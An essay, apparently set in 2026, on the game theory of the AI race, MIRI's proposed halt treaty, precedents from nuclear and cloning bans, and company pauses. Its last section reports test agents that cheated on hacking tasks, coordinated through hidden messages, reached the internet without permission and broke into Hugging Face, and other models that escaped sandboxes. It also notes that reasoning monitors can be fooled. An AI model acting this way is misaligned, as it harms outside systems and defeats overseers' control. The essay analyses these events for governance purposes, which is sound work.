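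Each company's choice then depends on how far it trusts the other. With these scores, A should halt if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to halt. Two companies that both want to stop might still race for years because each doubts that the other will stop.

Suppose instead that the lone racer gets 100, perhaps because it would dominate the world economy. A now does better by racing whether B halts (100 against 99) or races (90 against 88). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 90, though each would have got 99 if both had halted.

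The two games differ in only one payoff, but it determines whether a company that stops first can start a general halt. In the assurance game, if A halts visibly, B's best reply is to halt too, and A gains nine points. If B races anyway, A loses only two. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's best reply is to keep racing, so A gives up the race to B and is left with a payoff of 88.

A treaty could help in both games. In the assurance game, it mainly has to give each company confidence that the other will comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also has to make cheating unprofitable. Here that requires an expected penalty of more than one point, so if inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be more than two points. That penalty would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. Companies need a treaty most when AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, though people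 often treat that as a reason to give up on one.

The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will halt. Suppose A has five rivals, each 80% likely to halt regardless of what the others do, and the halt fails if even one of them keeps racing. The chance that all five halt is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A would then keep racing, even though each rival was likely to halt.

### Which game they are playing

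The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, works out how the answer depends on the risk. Let W be how much better it is to win the race safely than for nobody to build superintelligence, and let D be how much worse a catastrophe is. If q is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, racing alone is worth (1 − q) × W − q × D on average. A joint halt is worth zero, because nothing changes. Racing alone is therefore better than a joint halt only if

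q < W/(W + D).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is below a certain threshold, and an assurance game when the risk is above it. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement. Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building superintelligence is the same as "firing" it. He thought a country that held back could not retaliate if its rival secretly built an aligned superintelligence, so stopping made sense only if the risk was well above 50%. His threshold follows from the model only if winning is at least as good as a catastrophe is bad. Most people would surely say that everyone dying is much worse than winning is good, and for them an estimate like Hubinger's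 could make a joint halt more attractive than winning.

The people in charge might not think like most people. One commenter pointed out that winning the race could mean living more or less forever. In Bostrom's simplest model, a leader who cared only about his own lifespan would choose racing alone over a joint halt at any risk below 97%. The post's author replied that most government leaders aren't thinking about life extension, but the heads of AI companies may well be.

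The companies may also disagree about the risk. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a company that puts the risk at 25% would halt if its rival did. A rival that puts it at 2% would race regardless, and the worried company, knowing this, would race as well, so one unconvinced competitor is enough to keep the race going. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Persuading people like LeCun that the danger is real could therefore give everyone else a reason to halt, without any new law.

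The model makes the simplifying assumption that the first superintelligence determines the whole outcome, so a loser's badly built AI can do no harm. If the loser's AI could also kill everyone, then at high enough levels of risk each side would do better to halt even if the other raced, because a second project would only add to the danger.

Irving thinks the real situation is already close to that. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". Irving argues that it isn't rational for anyone to work on making frontier models more capable, and that when one person or laboratory stops, others find it easier to stop. He adds that this wouldn't be true at a lower level of risk. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree in August 2026, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

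### Whether a careful company should stay in the race

The usual defence of a company like Anthropic is that somebody will build superintelligence, so it is better for somebody careful to do it. If Anthropic closed, its customers and most of its researchers would probably move to its competitors. Governments reason the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

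Suppose, again with invented figures, that three companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the careful one does and 25% if either of the others does. With all three in the race, the average risk is about 21.7%. If the careful company leaves, the risk rises to 25%, so staying lowers it by about 3.3 percentage points.

But a third strong competitor also makes the others hurry. If that haste added four percentage points to the risk at every company, the average risk would be 25.7%, and the careful company would do better to leave. The defence depends on the company being much safer than the others, having a good chance of finishing first, and not speeding them up by much.

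These conditions can conflict. A company has to build frontier models to have a good chance of finishing first, but better models make its rivals hurry. Competition can also make the company less cautious, as it did when Anthropic gave up its promise to stop. If the careful company's risk rose from 15% to 20%, staying would lower the average risk by only 1.7 points, and much less haste would be enough to cancel the benefit.

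Anthropic's own history complicates the argument. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017 and, by Alexander's account, led a group at OpenAI that put safety first and usually lost to those who put business first. He and several colleagues then left and founded Anthropic, adding another leading company to the race. The founders of each new company can honestly believe that theirs is the careful one, but if they all reason this way, the result is a crowded race that none of them wanted.

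The calculation leaves out one benefit of staying, which is influence. Anthropic's employees supplied almost half of the signatures on the July letter, and a government may listen more to a company with a leading model than to a campaign group. If Anthropic's example lowered the risk at the other two companies from 25% to 22%, the average would fall to 19.7%. But a leading company that stopped would also get a lot of attention, and in an assurance game its rivals might stop too. No leading company has tried this, so we don't know how its rivals would respond.

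The same reasoning applies to a single employee, though one person's work affects the race much less. Open's *AI could kill us all* observes that one researcher leaving Anthropic won't stop the companies from building more capable models. Coxon's absence may have had very little effect on Anthropic, but his reasons for leaving reached a huge audience, and explaining them did more to slow the race than the resignation itself.

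The employee's job also matters. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so in his own view his work added to the danger. Hubinger works on alignment, so he can believe everything Coxon believes and still think his own work makes a catastrophe less likely.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, is in a similar position. He puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

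Irving still thinks many safety researchers should leave the companies. He argues that the companies already have so many that one more adds little, while governments and non-profits have few and badly need more. He also says it would probably be bad if they all left at once. If Irving is right, Hubinger may do well to stay at Anthropic, but the next person who applies to join his team may do better to work for a government.

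## Whether a halt could be achieved and would reduce the risk

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a halt has to cover the whole world. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped developing AI on its own, and that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. Their draft treaty describes what governments would have to do. The case for a halt assumes that governments could do this and that the risk would fall if they did.

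### From an off switch to a halt

Six months earlier, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) had divided MIRI's preferred course into two stages. (Peter Barnett is not the Matthew Barnett who warns about indefinite pauses.) Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop AI development on demand. Later they would use it to halt development, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could resume safely.

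The two researchers compare this course with three others and rate the dangers of each.

| Course | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

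These ratings are judgements, and the first row describes a successful halt. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately as a drawback. If an attempted halt collapsed, the world could end up in one of the scenarios in the other rows, so the table is no help in deciding whether to attempt one.

### What the treaty would require

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead the coalition, since no agreement could work without them. Its central rule would prohibit training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

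When MIRI proposed its cap on training compute, companies were already exceeding it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. People could keep using existing models under the proposal.

To enforce the cap, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computer owners.

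Registering only new chips would be easier, but it would leave the old ones available for a secret project. Although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, such a project needs a certain number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. A voluntary register wouldn't work either, because China and America would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Inspectors would then check that the chips were not being used to train large new models. Running existing models would still be allowed. At first the inspectors would need constant physical access to the machines. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips so that fewer visits were needed.

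The size of a training run is only a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting system is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an ideal agreement might base approval of each system on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. Researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what a safety case should contain, so verification plans rely on counting the operations used in training instead. Inspectors can at least agree on the count, but a dangerous system might need fewer operations than the limit allows.

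Inspections can detect secret cheating, but they can't stop a country that expels the inspectors. Against such a country, the draft treaty relies first on export controls and sanctions, then on whatever other means countries have "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which could include anything from a cyberattack to an airstrike. Because the treaty leaves existing chips intact, a country that withdrew might need little time to start a large training run. Krueger's plan to dismantle the chips would reduce this danger. Scher and colleagues accept the danger because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

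The coalition could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that the methods worked on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They admitted that the political will didn't exist and that the technical situation could get worse.

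### Why ideas are harder to control than chips

AI chips are expensive, come from very few factories, and use a lot of electricity when many run together. A better algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics. It can come from a small team, and anyone can copy it for free. If a treaty controlled only chips, AI would continue to improve through better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. A single invention can produce a larger drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, and it would arrive with little warning.

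Each hidden chip therefore becomes more dangerous over time. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed for a year would do about 2.5 × 10²³, a quarter of the treaty's cap. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after five years the same computation would produce a model that would originally have taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. The coalition could keep lowering its limits to compensate, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong.

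In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, asks how long a secret project would need to catch up with a leader that had paused. He uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The catch-up time is the halving time multiplied by log₂(1/s), where s is the secret project's computing power as a share of the leader's. Carlsmith gives the results for shares of 10% and 1% with an eight-month halving time, and the other figures follow from the formula.

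| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

By then the secret project would only have matched the best AI from before the pause, which may be well short of superintelligence. The figures in the table also depend on algorithms continuing to improve at the old rate. During a real halt, far fewer people would work on them, with far less computing power for experiments. If progress were four times slower, so that the requirement halved every 32 months, a project with 1% of the leader's computing power would need almost 18 years.

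This is why MIRI wants to restrict research too. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. But the treaty needs to say which research it forbids, which is difficult because the same discovery can make a model both safer and more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how to check compliance but leaves open which research to forbid.

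Carlsmith expects that a determined government would enforce such a law fairly well at home, as governments already do with chemical weapons research. America would find it much harder to be confident that China has no secret team of researchers, and the surveillance needed to be sure would itself be frightening. He concludes that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, but he seriously doubts it could do so for decades.

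That is a problem for MIRI, which thinks alignment may take decades. It matters less if, as Carlsmith expects, the first few years of extra research are the most valuable.

### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith names three "security factors" for developing advanced AI safely. *Safety progress* is the ability to make each new level of AI safe. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

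He is most confident about gaining the ability to restrain AI development before deciding whether to use it, which he calls "building the brakes". Someone who is unsure about a halt can support this, just as a driver who doesn't plan to stop still wants brakes. If governments wait for proof of danger before they start looking for the chips, they may agree to stop and have no way to do so. However, the brakes include a register of every large collection of chips, which gives governments some of the power that critics of a halt fear.

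Carlsmith thinks that people who admit survival might require restraint but still oppose it are in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". But he also thinks some advocates of a halt are wrong to consider it worthwhile even at a risk of 1% or less, or to demand something like a formal proof of safety before it ends. Other dangers continue during a halt, so he would keep weighing the benefits of another year against the harms.

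He also distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping further development) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Many advocates of a halt plan only the red-lighting and leave the green-lighting for later. If a halt is likely to last years rather than decades, there is little time to work out how to end it.

Approval is fairly simple within one country. A company shows its safety case to a regulator, which keeps the company's secrets and doesn't compete with it. Approval is much harder between rival countries. Suppose America wants to train a new model and has to explain its methods to an international body with Chinese staff. American officials would expect those methods to reach Beijing, where a secret project could use them. The process for ending the halt safely would then help someone break it. Countries could share all their algorithms openly, but the leading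 country would give up its lead.

The same difficulty lies behind Carlsmith's main worry, that a halt could concentrate power. America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, but no neutral body can do this for AI in the United States and China. There would therefore be pressure for one country to become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else, or for countries to merge AI development into one international project, which would give whoever controlled it control of the most powerful technology in the world.

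Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company managed to build an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with very little to restrain them. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers the present course, but strict national regulation might avoid both dangers.

Carlsmith's other major worry is that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. A treaty that stopped AI development everywhere would in principle prevent this, but democracies might obey rules that others ignored, or have to share their algorithms to get approval for new models. He thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. Still, he believes humanity should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI, and that limited or temporary success would be worthwhile.

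### What earlier bans show

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The moratorium had no inspections and ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and soon exploded the largest bomb in history. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections to detect them. France and China didn't sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

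The Partial Test Ban Treaty worked best where outsiders could see a violation. It didn't ban underground nuclear tests, so countries moved their tests underground and went on improving their weapons. A treaty that limited large training runs but not research might have a similar result, with researchers improving AI in ways that inspectors couldn't see.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 members. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons haven't. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and now have them, and North Korea left and built its own. Four exceptions in more than half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons, but if MIRI is right that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, even one exception to a halt could be too many. The treaty also let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a halt would require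 the most from the countries that are furthest ahead.

A nuclear weapon is useful to its owner, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner too. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to comply with a halt that nuclear powers never had for limiting their weapons, though leaders who expected to keep control would not have that reason.

Many countries outlaw human reproductive cloning and the editing of embryos that will become children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The ban remained in place, but a small team had broken it before the authorities intervened.

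| Technology | Profit | Visibility to outsiders | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | None | High above ground, lower below it | High |
| Nuclear weapons | Very little | Fairly high, because making the fuel takes large plants | Very high |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Small so far | Low, because a small laboratory is enough | Very little |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High for large training runs, low for research | Very high |

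Frontier AI is the only one of the four that combines high profit with high military value. The ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, succeeded against a profitable industry, but manufacturers could switch to substitutes. MIRI's treaty offers a partial substitute by allowing narrow AI, such as self-driving cars. This would satisfy some customers but not a company or army that wanted superintelligence.

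The draft treaty's closest precedent for banning a weapon in advance is the protocol against blinding laser weapons. Its first article forbids countries to use such lasers, while a halt on AI has to prevent anyone from building the technology. Scher and colleagues say all these precedents show only that governments can put such measures into practice, and that whether the measures would work on AI is a separate question.

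### How a halt could backfire

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would damage alignment research. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They worked on theory and toy problems, and Belrose thought they achieved very little. She expected the same stagnation during a pause.

One reader replied that the failure of the old methods doesn't show that the new ones will work. Her argument is also weaker now, because a halt in 2026 would leave researchers with far more capable models to study than they had in 2023. The argument still has some force for people who hope more advanced AI will do the alignment research itself. MIRI considers that plan an irresponsible gamble, since early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trying to.

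Belrose's larger fear was tyranny. In the discussion of her essay, she put the chance of it at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause worked, and the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1% to 2%. With those numbers a halt would obviously be a mistake. But her estimate for tyranny would be decisive even for someone who thought AI ten times more dangerous than she did. If the risk from AI is 20%, a perfect halt can reduce it by at most 20 percentage points, and a 35% chance of a tyranny as bad as extinction would more than cancel that.

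A critic asked whether she was imagining a new world body with its own military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. She thought a global halt would very likely need something like the world body. Inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades without any world government, which suggests that she was too pessimistic. However, chips are harder to track than nuclear plants, and researchers are harder still. A halt of a few years that controls large data centres seems much less likely to produce a tyranny than one that polices research for decades.

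Bostrom and Karnofsky also warned of a sudden jump in AI's abilities when a pause ends. If algorithms improved threefold every year during a five-year pause, the same chips could do the work of 243 times as many by the end. Society would have had no chance to adapt to the steps in between.

One reply, from yams in *yams's shortform*, is that AI progress has wildly accelerated chip manufacturing. Companies build more chips and power stations because each new model creates demand for them, so a pause would also slow the build-up. Restrictions on research would slow algorithmic progress. Governments could also lift the limits gradually, and few people propose removing them all at once. But a sudden jump in capabilities is most likely if the agreement breaks down and every country starts racing at once, and governments can't plan for that breakdown to be gradual.

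The possibility of secret projects could be enough to cause that breakdown. Scher and colleagues say world leaders might have to weigh the danger that a hidden project builds superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. A government that wrongly suspected a rival of cheating could abandon the treaty needlessly. Secret developers would also have no outside inspectors, and probably fewer safety researchers.

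A halt can gain time even if some chips evade control. Carlsmith calculates that a hidden project with 1% of the leader's computing power would need more than four years to catch up. Whether the delay reduces the risk depends on what everyone else does in those years. If researchers make little progress on safety and a careless group then takes the lead, the delay could leave humanity worse off.

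In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects to pausing AI because stopping and later resuming "in a worse position" looks like a blunder. He prefers pacing, which would let governments speed up or slow down development depending on whether institutions are coping. He admits that nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice.

### Whether a pause would ever end

In 2023, Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%, defining it as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. His estimate therefore includes pauses that eventually end. Governments might pass such a law deliberately or keep extending a temporary one. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country, and the last ones shut in 2023.

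A pause on AI might also drag on, because no test result will fully reassure people who expect a dangerous AI to fool its inspectors. Barnett doubted that companies could prove their systems safe within decades. Fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities would give governments another reason to extend the pause.

Other moratoriums have ended fairly quickly. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed most of them the next year under new safety rules. The United States stopped funding some research on making viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later with a new system of review. In both cases there were written rules for restarting, which is a practical reason to plan from the beginning for how AI development would be allowed to resume.

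wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that a pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it. The essay, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, says that only two basic forces push AI forward, the falling price of computing and the growth of investment. Investment depends on momentum and on the mood of the markets. If a pause frightened investors away, AI would enter a long winter from which it would be hard to restart. The essay considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

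Katja Grace, lead author on AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, had taken the opposite view on the same forum twenty days earlier. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she says the risk is low that a halt would last an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who doesn't want her to put the fire out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as wonderful as its supporters say. She also thinks the fear of a permanent pause gives too much weight to the judgement of people today, as if later generations couldn't decide for themselves.

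Grace has the better argument about a halt that leaves the chip industry alone. The price of computing has fallen by half roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a training run that costs $10 billion now would cost about $300 million in 10 to 15 years, even if algorithms didn't improve. If investors lost confidence, the delay could be long, but eventually somebody could afford to try again. Barnett himself thought that any country that broke a pause could become enormously rich, and that only something like a world government could prevent this for long.

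A pause is therefore most likely to become permanent if a government is powerful enough to suppress AI everywhere, the tyranny Belrose feared, or if the halt dismantles the chip factories, as Krueger wants, because computing would then stop getting cheaper. The features that make a halt harder to break also make it harder to end, so someone who wants a halt to last decades has to accept a greater risk that it becomes permanent than someone who wants it to last five years.

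### From an open letter to a summit

For years, many people who feared AI didn't seriously consider slowing it down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mocks researchers who were willing to believe they might build a machine that could turn the world into a paradise, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate many people. The essay argues that people should think about slowing down before they reject the idea, but doesn't insist that it is right.

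In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The proposal required rivals to trust one another without any means of checking, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a treaty with inspections could work.

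Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

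As the magazine's headline suggests, a ban on precursors may cover systems that people already use. MIRI's cap has the same problem, which MIRI addresses by letting existing models continue. A law that bans only finished superintelligence would avoid this problem but might take effect too late.

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military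 SI...* (2026) adds that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included it.

None of this limits what either country may build, but it resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan, which begins with confidence-building and transparency and adds restrictions later. Arms control has often developed this way, but slowly. The START treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

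Many people who fear AI don't expect to have nine years. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could arrive by about early 2028 without a slowdown. If researchers haven't solved alignment by then, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, or very strict pacing, within six to twelve months. He recommends persuading the companies directly, or lobbying California. He would turn to Congress or the Trump administration if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in gave them a reason to act.

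These routes are faster than a treaty but would leave China free to continue, so MIRI estimates they might gain only about six months. Lifland sees an American pause partly as a way to show China that the United States is serious, which could make a treaty more likely. That might work if Chinese leaders also fear losing control of AI, but otherwise they may use the time to catch up.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports a global pause, ideally for decades, but wants a fallback in case the campaign for one fails. Under the fallback, leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted, and use the time to study systems on the brink of superintelligence. This requires careful companies to be ahead and to employ good safety teams. Alexander objects to the demand that those companies stop now whatever their rivals do, because he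 thinks it sacrifices the fallback for at best a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause. An off switch would be useful under either plan, so the disagreement is mainly about when careful companies should stop.

### Whether accidents or lost jobs could win support for a ban

Cappelen and colleagues suggested that people relying on a ban should prepare to use AI accidents to win support for one. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred argue that this plan has moral and practical flaws. They doubt that it is morally acceptable to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. Companies could also describe a small accident as a fault they can fix, while a huge one might come too late. And a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, in which case there would be no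 warning accident.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses might join a movement to stop it. It would be much larger than the present AI safety community and better at organising across borders. People who have never worried about extinction would have a reason to support a ban. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) is a guide to verification written for friends who know little about AI safety but already support a slowdown because of issues such as lost jobs.

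The two philosophers think the job losses must come as a sudden shock. If jobs disappear slowly, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. This might mean supporting faster automation in the short run and opposing measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They consider this less objectionable than relying on accidents, because most people already accept that a firm may replace its workers with machines if it gives them proper notice.

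But someone who opposes a basic income so that the unemployed will become angry is using them, and they could rightly resent it, whereas a firm that automates a factory isn't trying to make its workers suffer. The plan might also need one group to speed up automation while another organised the backlash, and Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan could defeat itself if the public found out. Campaigners could avoid both problems by supporting workers who would lose their jobs anyway and asking for their help with a ban.

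Mass unemployment could make a treaty harder to reach. Sterri and Skjelbred note that it might increase support for authoritarian leaders, raise tensions between countries and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Unemployment might also come too late, if companies use their best systems for research before other industries adopt them. They reply that investors will want to see profitable products first, so automation should spread before AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everyone.

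A movement to protect jobs might not demand a ban that would reduce the risk of extinction. Workers could win a law against replacing them with AI while companies continued to develop more powerful systems in their own data centres. They might also oppose alignment research, seeing it as a step towards the machines that would replace them. Campaigners who fear extinction would have to persuade these workers to support limits on training and research as well as on layoffs.

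## What AI governance has achieved so far

No mass movement against AI exists yet, but companies and governments have already tried to restrain its development. In 2026 the leading companies interrupted some of their own training and let outside investigators into their offices. The US government forced one of them to withdraw two models, and President Trump later signed a voluntary agreement with six. If reform can bind AI developers, this record should contain some sign of it. For each measure, it matters who could have compelled the company to act, because Anthropic has already dropped one promise that nobody could enforce.

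### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began as a test of AI agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a research model the company never planned to release was mainly responsible. Of the 898 test problems, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. Agents working on these problems looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another and reached the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. A few agents identified this as wrong and refused to take part.

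Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that it is fair to call the model's behaviour "rogue" if that means it was far outside what OpenAI intended. He didn't think the model had developed malicious goals.

The most worrying part of OpenAI's account is the warnings it missed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed what they could see and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face. Almost eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down.

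OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company believes the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

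Reformers can fairly conclude that known precautions would probably have prevented the break-in, and that a law could have required them. But one of the richest AI companies in the world had those precautions and didn't use them, which supports people who doubt that developers will stay careful. The monitoring also works only if a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. Fortune (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. The monitoring might therefore miss the intentions of a system capable of killing everyone.

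### Stopping for a fortnight

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment work, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of the month. It also introduced a rule that staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

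OpenAI stopped training again the next month. On 20 September, a research model got limited internet access from an environment that should have prevented it. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the company abandoned the training run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

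An alarm after 15 minutes is much better than one after eight weeks. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI now has a central system, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to halt the output even if the system itself goes down.

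Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had got out of test environments and reached real systems. According to 北京商报, two affected companies didn't notice the incidents until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training that it defined as "non-essential".

| Dates in 2026 | What stopped | Who decided | How long it lasted |
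|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Access to two finished Anthropic models | US Commerce Department | 19 days |
| Announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI | OpenAI | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run |
| Summer | Some training at Anthropic | Anthropic | Over by 9 September |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |

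These events show that a leading AI company will sometimes interrupt its work for safety, which helps defenders of a halt, who often hear that stopping is impossible. But the companies chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that both companies were slowing some releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

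A short pause is weak evidence of how a company would behave if pausing were very expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that you think a company is equally likely to be careful regardless of cost or careful only when it costs little. After an embarrassing break-in, the first kind of company would have a 95% chance of pausing for two weeks. The second kind might have an 80% chance, since the pause costs little and reassures the public. Seeing the pause should then raise your confidence that the company is careful regardless of cost from 50% to only about 54%.

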